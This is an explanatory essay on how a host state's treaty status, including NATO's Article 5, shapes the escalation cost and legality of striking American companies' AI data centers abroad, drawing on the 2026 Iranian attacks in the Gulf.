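# How a Host State's Treaty Status Changes the Cost of Striking Its Data Centers

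## How can a security promise to a host state protect a data center?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, along with power and cooling equipment. American companies run many of these sites outside the United States. The country where a data center is located is its *host state*. Some host states have a ratified defense treaty with the United States, some have a looser assurance, and some have neither. An adversary considering a strike on a data center has reason to care about this difference because it affects who would strike back and how hard.

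The United States hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing as of May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). American companies also operate much of the rest. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value, and 56 percent of those with a reported AI use. These figures are rough because they measure investment rather than computing capacity. The researchers also found no operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total, so the true American share may be higher. Their count stopped in late 2024, before President Trump announced agreements to build very large AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

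More data center construction abroad is likely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its lifetime. Before the 2026 war with Iran, getting a project from approval to running chips took about 22 months in the UAE, compared with about 24 in the United States. Some customers also need a data center nearby for speed, and some countries' laws require certain data to stay within their borders. Opposition to data centers is also growing inside the United States. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their own area.

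A data center abroad can be easier to hit than one at home. Data centers everywhere are large, fixed and dependent on outside power and water, but Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that a location inside the United States or China gives some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Fences and cameras keep out intruders on foot but don't stop drones. Kahn (2026) explains in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that an attacker can also shut a site down without touching the server halls, by destroying exposed cooling units or generators. Iran's strikes on Amazon sites in March 2026 showed that a government will attack data centers. Future attackers may have stronger motives than Iran did. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a world in which rival powers keep one another's most threatening AI projects under threat of sabotage,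 ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centers or their power plants.

Distance protects a data center in Texas, and so does the near certainty that the United States would retaliate for an attack on its own territory. A security promise to a host state might reproduce this second deterrent abroad.

### The kinds of promise

The stronger state that has promised to help protect a host is the *patron*, here usually the United States. Discouraging an attack on another state by threatening to respond on its behalf is *extended deterrence*. It is harder than deterring an attack on oneself, since an adversary may doubt that the patron would accept the costs of a war over someone else's territory. American promises vary a good deal in how much they do to remove that doubt. From most to least formal, a host's *treaty status* can be:

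- A ratified defense treaty, which has the Senate's consent and commits the United States to act if the ally suffers an *armed attack*, the legal threshold above which a state may use force in self-defense. Japan has one.
- An executive assurance, which a president gives alone, as President Trump did in his September 2025 order pledging to defend Qatar.
- A consultation agreement, which promises talks after an attack and no more than talks, as in the 2023 agreement with Bahrain.
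- A partner designation, such as the Major Non-NATO Ally status that Kuwait holds. The eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, defines this status by reference to the laws on foreign assistance and arms exports, and it carries no promise to defend anyone.
- None, as with Malaysia, where American firms are investing heavily in data centers across the strait from Singapore.

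A host can hold several of these at once. Qatar became a Major Non-NATO Ally in March 2022, the third in the Persian Gulf after Bahrain and Kuwait, according to the Arms Control Association's *Colombia, Qatar Named Non-NATO Allies* (2022). CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* treats the 2025 order as a notable upgrade on that status.

The formality of a promise is also a poor guide to how much it commits a country to do. Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump’s Order Pledging to Defend Qatar’s Security* finds the commitments in the Qatar order as far-reaching as those the United States has made to its closest treaty allies, and well beyond the promises to consult that Bahrain and Ukraine received. But the order lacks the backing of Congress. The Senate resolved in 1969 that a national commitment of this sort can come only from the executive and legislative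 branches acting together, and any later president can revoke an executive order alone. An adversary therefore has to guess whether the order's strong wording or its weak procedure better predicts what an American president would do.

A state can be politically close to the United States without having an American security promise. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to build AI infrastructure mainly with dependable democracies, partly because data centers in the Gulf will become "tempting military targets". Their proposed coalition includes India, which has no American defense treaty. An attacker may therefore have little American retaliation to fear even when the host is dependable in their sense.

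All of these promises are made to states, not to companies. Richardson and colleagues explain that the United States has some legal authority over a data center abroad if its operator is American, because governments may regulate their own nationals' conduct in other countries. But that authority does not commit the United States to defend the data center. The United States has also made no promise specifically about AI infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls the absence of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap and recommends credible commitments to specific responses, such as sanctions, when a state attacks American AI infrastructure or steals a model. Until such commitments exist, an adversary must judge how the United States would respond mostly from its promise to the host.

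### The escalation cost of a strike

The *escalation cost* of a strike is the retaliation the attacker expects to suffer because of it, weighted by how likely that retaliation is. For a host state h and a method of attack m:

escalation cost = a(m) × [r_p(h,m) × C_p + r_h(h,m) × C_h]

The term a(m) is the chance of *attribution*, meaning that the victims establish who carried out the attack well enough to justify a response. It depends on the method. For a missile strike, a is close to 1 because radars and satellites can trace a ballistic missile to its launch site. For sabotage or a cyberattack it may be far lower, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends cyberattacks over physical ones partly because some of them leave few overt signs of intrusion. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this uncertainty with a defender that any of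 several attackers may strike. The defender sees only a noisy signal of which one did before it decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

Inside the bracket, r_p(h,m) is the chance that the patron retaliates once it knows who attacked, and C_p is the damage the patron would then do. r_h(h,m) and C_h are the same quantities for the host. Damage can be military, economic or diplomatic, as long as it is all measured on one scale. Both chances depend on the method as well as the host, because a government that would send bombers after a missile strike might send only a protest note over a ruined rack of chips.

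In the formula, treaty status can matter mainly through r_p, which varies more between hosts than the other terms for the patron's response. C_p differs little from one host to the next because the United States is the patron in nearly every case of interest, and a(m) depends on the method. Hosts also differ in what they could do by themselves. A host with long-range missiles and a large air force imposes some cost on an attacker even if the patron stays out.

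The formula also shows that a treaty's effect depends on whether the attack can be traced. Because a(m) multiplies the whole bracket, a treaty that raises r_p from one-half to nearly 1 adds a great deal to the cost of an open missile strike, but very little to the cost of an attack that is hard to trace, and nothing when a = 0.

All of these terms are the attacker's own estimates, and an attacker that misjudges r_p could strike a host the patron intended to defend. The terms are also not fully independent. A patron will probably want stronger proof before it bombs a country than before it sanctions one, so attribution good enough for sanctions may be too weak for bombing. A simple weighted sum treats a one percent chance of ruin like a certain loss one-hundredth the size, though a regime that fears for its survival may not weigh them equally. The formula is much better for comparing hosts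 and methods than for forecasting whether a strike will happen.

### Strikes in peacetime and strikes in war

An attacker that is already at war with the patron is in a different position. It is suffering American attacks now and expects more tomorrow, whether or not it hits a data center. What should influence its choice is the *added escalation cost*:

added escalation cost = expected retaliation with the strike − expected retaliation without it

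Here "retaliation" covers everything the patron and host would do to the attacker over the period in question, including actions unrelated to the data center. In peacetime, the attacker would expect almost no retaliation if it left the data center alone, so the added escalation cost is the escalation cost given by the formula. In wartime, it may expect nearly as much retaliation without the strike as with it. If a state expects 100 units of damage from a war already under way, and 105 if it also destroys a data center, the added escalation cost is 5, even if the patron is certain to respond.

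When a state that is already being bombed strikes a data center in a country that has some American security promise, the strike is weak evidence that the promise would fail to deter an attack in peacetime, because the attacker had already suffered most of the punishment that the promise threatened.

The added cost may still be above zero in wartime, though. Patrons usually fight with some restraint, and a strike on a new class of target could lead the patron to attack more kinds of targets itself, such as power stations. The host may also still be neutral. If it joins the war or opens its airfields to the patron, the attacker has a new enemy, and the terms r_h and C_h count nearly as much as in peacetime, even though the patron's share has shrunk.

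### How treaty status could change an attacker's estimate

Legal duty is the most obvious route. A treaty that obliges the patron to act raises r_p if the patron's leaders take legal obligations seriously, or if the treaty helps them win support at home for a response. No court can compel a president to use force, so the effect must come through politics.

A patron also has its reputation to protect. If it ignores an attack on one treaty ally, its other allies have grounds to doubt their own treaties, which gives it a reason to respond even when the data center itself is not worth a war. A consultation agreement creates much less of this pressure, since the patron can fulfill it by holding a meeting, and a partner designation creates almost none.

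Joint planning affects how fast and how well a patron can respond. Allies that share intelligence may identify an attacker sooner, which raises a(m), and allies that have already agreed on bases and command arrangements can do more damage in the first days, which raises C_p. Joint planning goes further than ordinary security cooperation such as training. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* judges that security cooperation is important for reassuring partners but has an unclear deterrent effect, so it is uncertain how much a partner designation deters attacks.

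Patron forces stationed in a host state can serve as a *tripwire force*: an attack that kills them is likely to draw the patron in, regardless of its written commitments. According to RAND, the ability to reinforce those forces quickly signals that an attack will fail, while additional strike assets signal that it will be punished. But bases are also targets, so troops that make a patron's response more likely in peacetime can put a nearby data center in danger once a war begins. Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Emirati AI campus, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

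The last route is the number of states that would join in. A promise from the United States alone puts one patron in the formula, while an alliance such as NATO could add many more, each with its own chance of responding and capacity for damage. A full version of the formula would give each ally a separate term; the short version above includes their contribution in C_p. This route may remain more effective than the others in wartime, because allies that have so far stayed out of the war have not yet used any of their means of retaliation.

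A host state that has no security promise today could also gain one because American companies have built data centers there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if training clusters become concentrated abroad, as chip manufacturing did in Taiwan, the United States may take on additional commitments to defend them.

### Punishment and protection

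Everything so far concerns deterrence by punishment, which aims to convince an adversary that an attack will bring it more harm than benefit. Defense Priorities, a think tank in Washington, distinguishes this from deterrence by denial, which aims to convince the adversary that the attack will not achieve its objective. For a data center, denial means air defenses, jammers, thick concrete and spare cooling equipment. These measures also protect the site if deterrence fails, which a threat of punishment cannot do.

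A simple inequality keeps the two apart. Let p be the chance that a strike disables the data center, V the value of that result to the attacker, and K the cost of the weapons. A strike is worth making when

p × V > K + added escalation cost

Threats of punishment increase the harm an attacker expects to suffer for a strike. Air defense and hardening lower the chance that the strike succeeds. Even if striking a host carries little risk of escalation, the host may still be a poor target, either because its defenses are good or because its data centers do nothing the attacker cares about.

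A patron can help deter an attack by threatening the attacker, and can help the host stop one by lending it interceptors. A treaty ally may still have no air defenses near its data centers, while a host with no treaty may buy excellent ones. Brookings cautions that hardening and air defense are costly and may not hold against sustained swarms of low-cost drones, or against attacks on the power supply outside a data center's fence.

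When the added escalation cost is small, as it can be in a war already under way, a host can still lower the left-hand side. The UAE appears to have reached that view. According to the officials and executives who spoke to Reuters, it will probably replace much of its planned 10-square-mile campus with a network of data centers across the country, and it is considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive inside mountains. Three of them said the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to final. Interceptors and underground sites would lower p, and dispersal would lower V because each successful strike would destroy a smaller part of the whole.

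## Is a strike on an American company's data center abroad an attack on the United States?

Under international law, a strike on an American company's data center abroad would usually not count as an attack on the United States. A data center in Abu Dhabi is on Emirati territory whoever owns it, so a missile that hits it is first of all an attack on the UAE. Schmitt and Watts explain that a state has authority over all property on its territory, public or private. CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, a legal analysis from a cyber defense center in Tallinn, applies the same rule to servers and networks. American ownership gives the United States an interest in the building but does not make the site US territory.

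If the United States used force, it would therefore normally do so to aid the host, as the state that was attacked. The host's treaty status bears on whether the United States would give that aid. If the United States could treat the strike as an attack on itself, treaty status would matter much less, because it could make the same claim wherever American companies build data centers.

### How serious an attack must be

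Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force between states. Article 51 preserves a right of individual or collective self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, holds that some unlawful uses of force are too minor to be armed attacks, so they do not trigger this right.

The leading case is the ICJ's *Nicaragua* judgment (1986). Nicaragua sued over American support for the contra rebels, and the United States defended its conduct as collective self-defense, chiefly of El Salvador. The court distinguished an armed attack from "a mere frontier incident" by its "scale and effects", but gave no numerical threshold. It held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack. It also held that before other states may use force to defend a victim, the victim must itself declare that it has suffered an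 armed attack and ask for help. If the force used against a state falls short of an armed attack, other states have no right to use force on its behalf.

A missile salvo that burned down a large AI campus would probably pass this test. The Oxford commentary on the UN Charter, in *Ch.VII Action with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, treats bombardment across a border as a classic armed attack if it has a certain scale and a major effect. A single drone that wrecks a few cooling units and hurts nobody is a harder case. Several such strikes might together count as an armed attack, though the commentary notes that states and scholars have been reluctant to accept particular claims of this kind.

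The "effects" of a strike on a data center are also hard to measure, because a small fire can take banks offline across a region. Lawyers already disagree about how to measure the effects of cyberattacks. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, some of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential restatement of the law on cyber operations, would count severe harm to critical infrastructure among these effects even if nothing is physically destroyed.

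Not everyone accepts the gap between force and armed attack. *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma* (2003) argues that a state may answer smaller attacks with immediate and proportionate military measures, though the Oxford commentary reports that most states disagree. The United States goes further, and in 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, restated its long-held position that any illegal use of force can trigger self-defense. An adversary estimating r_p, the chance that the patron retaliates, should give more weight to the US position than to the court's.

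Because the host must request help, it has something close to a legal veto. A small state that fears a second salvo might call the first one an accident, or ask only for interceptors. An adversary could therefore reduce its risk of escalation by frightening the host, even if American intentions stayed the same.

### Whether the owner's nationality counts

The United States has previously cited attacks on commercial property to justify using force. During the Iran–Iraq war, on October 16, 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later, American destroyers attacked two Iranian oil platforms. The following April, a mine damaged an American warship, the USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, and the Navy attacked two more platform complexes. The United States said it was defending itself, not the neutral states whose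 ships had been attacked. Defending those states would have required a request from them.

In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ found against the United States at almost every step. The United States bore the burden of proof, and the court found that it had not shown that Iran fired the missile at issue. The satellite images were unclear, and a Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile pass overhead gave his statement ten years later. The court gave little weight to press and industry reports blaming Iran because it could not tell what evidence they relied on. After a strike on a data center, salvaged drone parts and radar tracks could therefore matter a great deal.

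The court then asked whether the incidents would have amounted to an armed attack on the United States if Iran had been behind all of them. One involved the *Texaco Caribbean*, an American-owned tanker that struck a mine. The tanker was not flying an American flag, so an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. On this reasoning, the case for treating a strike on an Amazon or Microsoft data center abroad as an attack on the United States looks even weaker. A ship at sea is tied to one state by its flag, while a building's strongest legal tie is to the state where it stands.

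The court also considered what the attacker was aiming for. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometers away could only have been programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters, and no evidence showed that the mines were meant specifically for American ships. Intent would be easier to show for a data center. A drone that flies into an Amazon building was probably sent there, and *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iranian news agencies published a list of dozens of sites in the region, many belonging to American companies, as "enemy technology infrastructure". This would be strong evidence of intent, but it might not resolve the problem of ownership, which the court treated separately.

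A lawyer for the United States could argue from scale. The Oxford commentary reports a dispute over whether an attack on one merchant ship can ever count as an attack on its home state. But it accepts that attacks on a country's whole merchant fleet, or continuous attacks on essential parts of it, would count. A campaign against American data centers in several countries might threaten the United States in a comparable way, especially if its economy had come to depend on them. But this analogy is untested, and the fleet argument rests on the UN's 1974 definition of aggression, which lists fleets and armed forces but no commercial buildings.

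The United States would have a much stronger self-defense claim of its own if a strike hit servers inside an American base, or killed American troops stationed nearby, than if it hit only a company's data center. It would not need the host's request to act. The ICJ did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defense, and the Oxford commentary extends protection to a state's regular forces wherever they are.

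Even if the United States had a valid claim of self-defense, its response would have to be proportionate. The 1988 U.S. attack on Iranian oil platforms was part of a larger operation in which the Navy also destroyed two Iranian frigates. The International Court of Justice found the operation disproportionate to the mining that prompted it, which had damaged one ship and killed no one. A night strike on a lightly staffed data center might also kill no one, so a large military response to it could be disproportionate too.

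None of this stopped the United States at the time, since the judgment came fifteen years after American forces hit the last platform. An adversary that relied on the judgment to predict an American president's behavior would be taking a large risk.

### Force to protect citizens and their property

Under an older argument, a state may use force abroad to rescue its own people. Alcala and Nasu (2023), in *The Protection of Nationals Abroad and Non-Combatant Evacuation Operations*, use the best-known version, from the British jurist Humphrey Waldock, who set three conditions: the nationals face an imminent threat of injury, the local government cannot or will not protect them, and the operation is limited to protecting them. The usual example is Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda, which freed hostages from a hijacked airliner. The United States supported Israel's claim of self-defense.

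States have also used the doctrine as a pretext, as Britain did at Suez in 1956 and Russia did in Georgia in 2008 and in Ukraine in 2022. Alcala and Nasu answer that the risk of abuse is a policy concern and does not disprove the legal right, though they still consider the law unsettled. The Oxford commentary is more skeptical, reporting that most commentators reject the claim because an assault on citizens abroad does not endanger the security or existence of their state.

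The case is weaker still for property. Before the UN Charter, governments did claim a right to use force to protect property abroad, and Franck quotes a nineteenth-century American court, in *Durand v. Hollins*, on the government's duty to protect the "lives, liberty and property" of its people at home and abroad. In 2000 John Dugard, working for the UN's International Law Commission, proposed a narrow right to rescue nationals that expressly excluded their property. Even that proposal won little support, and it was eventually abandoned.

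Waldock's conditions help explain why lawyers draw the line there. A raid can save hostages who are in danger, but bombing a launch site cannot save a server hall that has already burned, and money can replace most of what was lost. The United States could argue that it had to protect the remaining data centers from further strikes, but stopping further attacks on a country is ordinary self-defense, and the host state has a much clearer right to that than the United States does.

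If the strike killed American technicians, the claim would be somewhat stronger. Alcala and Nasu think an isolated act of violence against individuals can hardly count as an attack on their state, but massive and systematic attacks on people because of their nationality could.

In a friendly host state, the United States can get much of what it needs by consent. The UAE can invite American interceptor crews onto its soil, which makes their presence lawful. But its consent cannot make American strikes on Iran lawful, because one state's consent does not excuse a wrong done to another. The company has even fewer options. The remedies that Hickey and colleagues describe, under contracts and investment treaties, are mainly claims against the host state, such as for failing to take due care to protect the site.

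### When a data center is a lawful military target

A separate body of law, the law of armed conflict, governs what states may attack once they are fighting. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so it does not determine who had the right to use force in the first place. If Iran had no right to attack the UAE, proof that the Pentagon was using an Amazon building there would not have given it one. The UAE would still have had its right of self-defense and its claim to any help the United States had promised. Similarly, destroying a purely civilian data center may be a war crime without giving the United States a right of self-defense.

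The test for a lawful target, or *military objective*, has two parts. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* works through how this applies to the cloud:

- A contract between Amazon and a military is not enough. The building that the attacker hits must itself serve the military, or be expected to.
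- Processing intelligence or running military AI models there would qualify. Having trained a model there before the war would not.
- In case of doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must presume the building is civilian. Striking it to find out what it does, which is how Iranian state television described the attacks, is unlawful.
- Backup copies elsewhere do not remove the military advantage, but they shrink it.

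The last point affects *proportionality*, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attacker may gain little from destroying one of five copies of a file, in which case it can justify little civilian harm. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, likewise treats redundancy as irrelevant to whether a site offers any military advantage.

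Proportionality is harder to apply when a data center holds both military and civilian data. Hickey and colleagues explain that cloud companies often run both on the same hardware and separate them only by software. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective and do not count damage to the civilian servers inside it, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that this damage does count. On both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable injury and death outside the building, such as harm to patients when a hospital loses its records, but not inconvenience such as a banking app going down. The American position therefore makes American companies' data centers easier to attack lawfully if any military uses them.

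The case for treating commercial *cloud regions*, the clusters of data centers that a provider runs in one area, as military objectives rests on how much armed forces now depend on them. Legal scholars told The Intercept (2026) that the cloud becomes a target when a military runs on it. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that American policy made the Gulf's data centers part of the war effort, citing reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran. Proximity strengthens the case somewhat, since AI that supports fast-moving operations works better on computers close to the fighting.

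Moffet and Travers (2026), by contrast, find no public evidence in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that the sites in the UAE and Bahrain served any military, and consider the strikes likely war crimes. They argue that even if some servers had been in military use, a bomb could not hit only those servers, so the attack might still have been indiscriminate. Just Security is more cautious about that conclusion but notes that American rules require cloud contractors to keep the government's data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorizes an exception.

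The case against treating data centers as military targets is stronger for whole cloud regions than for single sites. Responsible Statecraft argues from Amazon's cloud in general to particular buildings in the Gulf, but the legal test applies to each building. The answer could easily be different for a single site with a known military workload, as Buzatu (2026) also accepts in *Bombing Clouds*. Outsiders can rarely tell which sites have one. That secrecy should count in the building's favor legally, but it also lets an attacker claim military use with little risk of being proved wrong.

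States must take feasible steps to keep civilians away from the effects of attacks, and Moffet and Travers conclude that states should therefore physically separate military computing from civilian data centers. South Korea has a dedicated defense data center, and Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modular ones. UNIDIR warns that a state at war might attack data centers in neutral countries to cut off its enemy's access to cloud computing. Hosts without a defense treaty have a particular reason to insist on separation, because a host that accepts American military workloads takes on this danger without an American promise to defend it.

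### Data embassies

Some governments have tried to give data centers abroad a special legal status. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state records, such as its land and population registers, in a data center in Luxembourg. Estonia wanted its government to keep working if an invasion or a cyberattack disabled its servers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, and the servers and data are immune from search and seizure.

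Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would let data centers in the kingdom operate under a foreign country's law, by agreement with that country. France and the UAE announced plans for "virtual data embassies" the same year. Such arrangements reassure foreign customers that local courts and police cannot demand their files.

Data-embassy agreements offer little protection against a missile strike, because the immunity binds the host that agreed to it and places no new duty on a third state. The data center also remains on the host's territory, as an ordinary embassy does, despite the popular belief that embassies are foreign soil. The Oxford commentary reports that most states do not regard an attack on even a diplomatic mission as an armed attack on the sending state. The United States took the opposite view in 1980, when it described Iran's seizure of its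 embassy in Tehran as an armed attack. That claim would be weaker for a commercial data center with a data-embassy agreement, since it houses no diplomats.

Estonia's servers in Luxembourg are still well placed, because a missile that hit them would hit the territory of a NATO member.

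## What does NATO's Article 5 promise a host, and when would it cover a cyberattack?

Luxembourg and Estonia both belong to NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, so the United States and 30 other countries have promised to help defend each of them. Twelve countries signed the *North Atlantic Treaty* in 1949, and NATO now has 32 members, including Norway, Britain and Turkey. The three of the treaty's 14 articles that matter most for a data center are Article 4 on consultation, Article 5 on help after an attack, and Article 6 on where the promise applies.

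### What the treaty promises, and where

Under Article 4, the members consult whenever any of them believes its territory, independence or security is threatened. No armed attack is necessary, so a government could call a meeting over a suspicious fire at a data center's substation, but no member has to act afterward. Article 4 alone gives a host about as much as a consultation agreement does. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025) explains that members can act under Article 5 without first consulting under Article 4, and that an Article 4 meeting does not imply that Article 5 is being considered.

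Under Article 5, NATO members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America is an attack on them all, and that each will assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each ally must therefore help, but can choose how. The wording was a compromise between the European founders, who wanted American forces to deploy automatically, and the United States, which refused to promise that. Article 11 adds that members carry out the treaty through their own constitutional processes, which in some countries means asking parliament before sending troops abroad.

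Article 5 also doesn't require an ally to harm the attacker. If missiles destroyed a data center in Britain, the United States could send interceptor batteries and argue that it had met its obligation. The interceptors would lower p, the chance that the next strike succeeds, but would not add to the escalation cost of the first. So an adversary cannot predict from the treaty how large the American response would be, or even what kind.

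Article 6 limits where the promise applies. The promise covers members' territory in Europe and North America and their islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. Norway and Britain are simple cases. Most of Turkey is in Asia, so when Greece and Turkey joined, the members amended the article to include Turkish territory by name. That amendment mattered in 2026, when air defenses intercepted Iranian missiles near Turkey. In Norway, Britain and Turkey, the promise covers a data center because of its location, regardless of who owns it.

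The same rule excludes a data center in the UAE, which is not a member, even if a British, Norwegian or American company owns it. Outside the members' territory, Article 6 covers only their forces, ships and aircraft, and only in certain areas, chiefly the Mediterranean and the North Atlantic. The Gulf is not one of those areas, so an attack that killed American soldiers at Al Dhafra could bring the United States into a war without obliging any other ally to join. Even a member's own distant territory can fall outside the treaty area. Article 5 did not apply when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, because the islands are in the South Atlantic.

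Allies may still choose to help outside the treaty area, but the 2026 war with Iran suggests that an adversary need not expect them to. Several European countries restricted American military use of their bases, according to CNA's *Trump says 'ridiculous' for US to maintain current support for NATO* (2026).

### How the members invoke Article 5

The treaty sets out no procedure for invoking Article 5. According to NATO, the duty to assist arises when a member has suffered an armed attack and asks for or consents to collective action. A host can therefore keep its allies out by staying silent, as it can under general international law. Article 5 does not define an armed attack, and the allies judge each case separately.

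In practice, ambassadors from every member meet in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, and decide by consensus. One reluctant government could therefore block a joint declaration, and an adversary with a friendly government in the alliance could probably delay a collective response. But that government could not stop the United States or any other ally from taking military action on its own, because the duty falls on each ally individually and coordination through NATO does not prevent allies from taking separate measures.

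NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on September 11, 2001. The Council met the next evening and agreed that Article 5 would apply if the attack turned out to have come from abroad. It confirmed this on October 2, after a briefing on the investigation. Two days later, the allies agreed on eight measures, including sharing more intelligence, opening their airspace, ports and airfields, and guarding American facilities on their territory. Seven NATO radar planes then patrolled American skies until May 2002, and a naval force began watching for terrorists in the Mediterranean.

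The allies needed three weeks to settle who was responsible, even after an attack that killed thousands of people. They mostly offered support for a campaign the United States was going to lead anyway. The 2001 case also involved smaller allies helping a superpower, which is the reverse of what a host state would need. The United States has never had to decide under Article 5 whether to fight for a smaller ally, so the precedent offers little evidence about r_p, the chance that the patron retaliates.

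### How the allies extended the promise to cyberattacks

In 2007, Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn. For 22 days afterward, Russian hacktivists flooded the country's government, bank and news sites with traffic, according to Sarah Wiedemar, a cyber defense researcher at ETH Zurich, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum. Estonia asked its allies for help, and they discussed for the first time whether Article 5 could apply to a cyberattack.

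NATO's leaders agreed in 2014 that Article 5 could cover a cyberattack. Their *Wales Summit Declaration* says that such an attack might be "as harmful to modern societies as a conventional attack", and that the North Atlantic Council would decide "on a case-by-case basis" when to invoke Article 5. It sets no threshold in deaths, money or hours of lost service.

NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) accepts that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in some circumstances amount to an armed attack. Defense One (2021) judged "cumulative" the most important change in the text, because it lets the allies count a series of intrusions together. The leaders also agreed that their response "need not be restricted to the cyber domain", so they could answer a cyberattack with sanctions or military force.

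NATO's *2022 Strategic Concept*, the alliance's main statement of strategy, says that a single cyberattack or a "cumulative set" of them could be serious enough to count as an armed attack. NATO's leaders said the same about *hybrid operations*, which combine tools such as sabotage, hacking, disinformation and economic pressure. The Italian institute IAI noted that the cyber language was not new but thought that including it in this document gave NATO's staff a more stable mandate than a summit text could.

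In the 2023 *Vilnius Summit Communiqué*, NATO's leaders repeated the cyber language, restored the phrase "case-by-case basis", and promised "a united and determined response" to any deliberate attack on the allies' critical infrastructure. That last promise covers a data center only if its host counts it as critical infrastructure, as Britain has since 2024.

NATO's latest summit text, the *Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 8, 2026, does not address when a cyberattack could trigger Article 5. This probably reflects its length more than a change of policy, since it has six clauses, compared with nearly forty in 2024, according to DCU's *Don’t Look Back in Ankara*. NATO's public explanation of Article 5, updated in November 2025, still includes significant cyberattacks. But the Council also did not mention Article 5 when it condemned Russian cyberattacks on members' critical infrastructure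 five days after the summit. Instead, NATO (2026) reserved the right to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing".

In the Ankara text, the allies also commit to developing a "transatlantic warfighting cloud" and adopting powerful AI models. If that cloud runs in commercial buildings, those buildings could become lawful targets in a war, for the same reasons that apply to Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Unlike the Gulf states, the European hosts would already have a defense treaty when they accepted this risk.

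None of these texts settles which attacks on a data center would count. If malware burned out the chips and cooling pumps at a British site, the allies could judge the attack by its physical damage, as they would a bombing. An attack that erased customer data would be harder to classify because nothing physical would break. *NATO Self-Defense*, by Kumar, Brown and colleagues, adds that allies may disagree about severity, since a cyberattack that cripples one member's banks may look less serious to the others. It also notes that international law generally tolerates malware used for espionage. A rival that copied an AI model from a Norwegian server and left everything running would therefore be very unlikely to trigger Article 5, even if the model was worth more than the building.

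### Albania in 2022

Albania came closest to testing whether Article 5 covers a cyberattack. In July and September 2022, hackers stole, encrypted and destroyed data on Albanian government and private networks, and government websites and public services went down. Investigators traced the attack to four groups linked to the Iranian government. The hackers also ran an information campaign to discredit the Albanian government and an Iranian opposition group based in the country. Prime Minister Edi Rama compared the attacks to bombing a country, and Wiedemar reports that Rama's government considered invoking Article 5.

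The government had grounds to consider invoking Article 5. A foreign state appeared to be responsible, the attack damaged services that ordinary people used, and the allies had accepted a year earlier that cyber activities could add up to an armed attack. But Rama did not invoke it, and Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

Albania may have held back because a request to invoke Article 5 could have failed. The attack disrupted its government for a time, but it did not kill people or destroy buildings as a bombing would have. Every ally would have had to agree that this was an armed attack, which would have set a precedent for the next, larger case. If even one had refused, Iran and everyone else would have learned that an attack of this size would not bring a collective response. Albania could get technical help and diplomatic support without taking that risk.

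Difficulty with attribution does not seem to explain the outcome, since Albania was confident enough to blame Iran publicly and break off relations. In the escalation-cost formula, a(m) was high, but there was still no military response. An adversary planning to wipe the servers of a data center in a NATO country could reasonably take Albania as its nearest precedent, though the case would be a much poorer guide to an attack that caused deaths.

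### Does a vague threshold deter?

The allies have deliberately kept the threshold for Article 5 vague. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said that both the level of attack that would trigger it and the response "must remain purposefully vague", as quoted in Prucková's *Cyber attacks and Article 5*, a 2022 note from NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn. Prucková explains that an adversary that does not know the threshold may stay well below it. If the allies published the threshold, an adversary would also know how much it could do without triggering Article 5.

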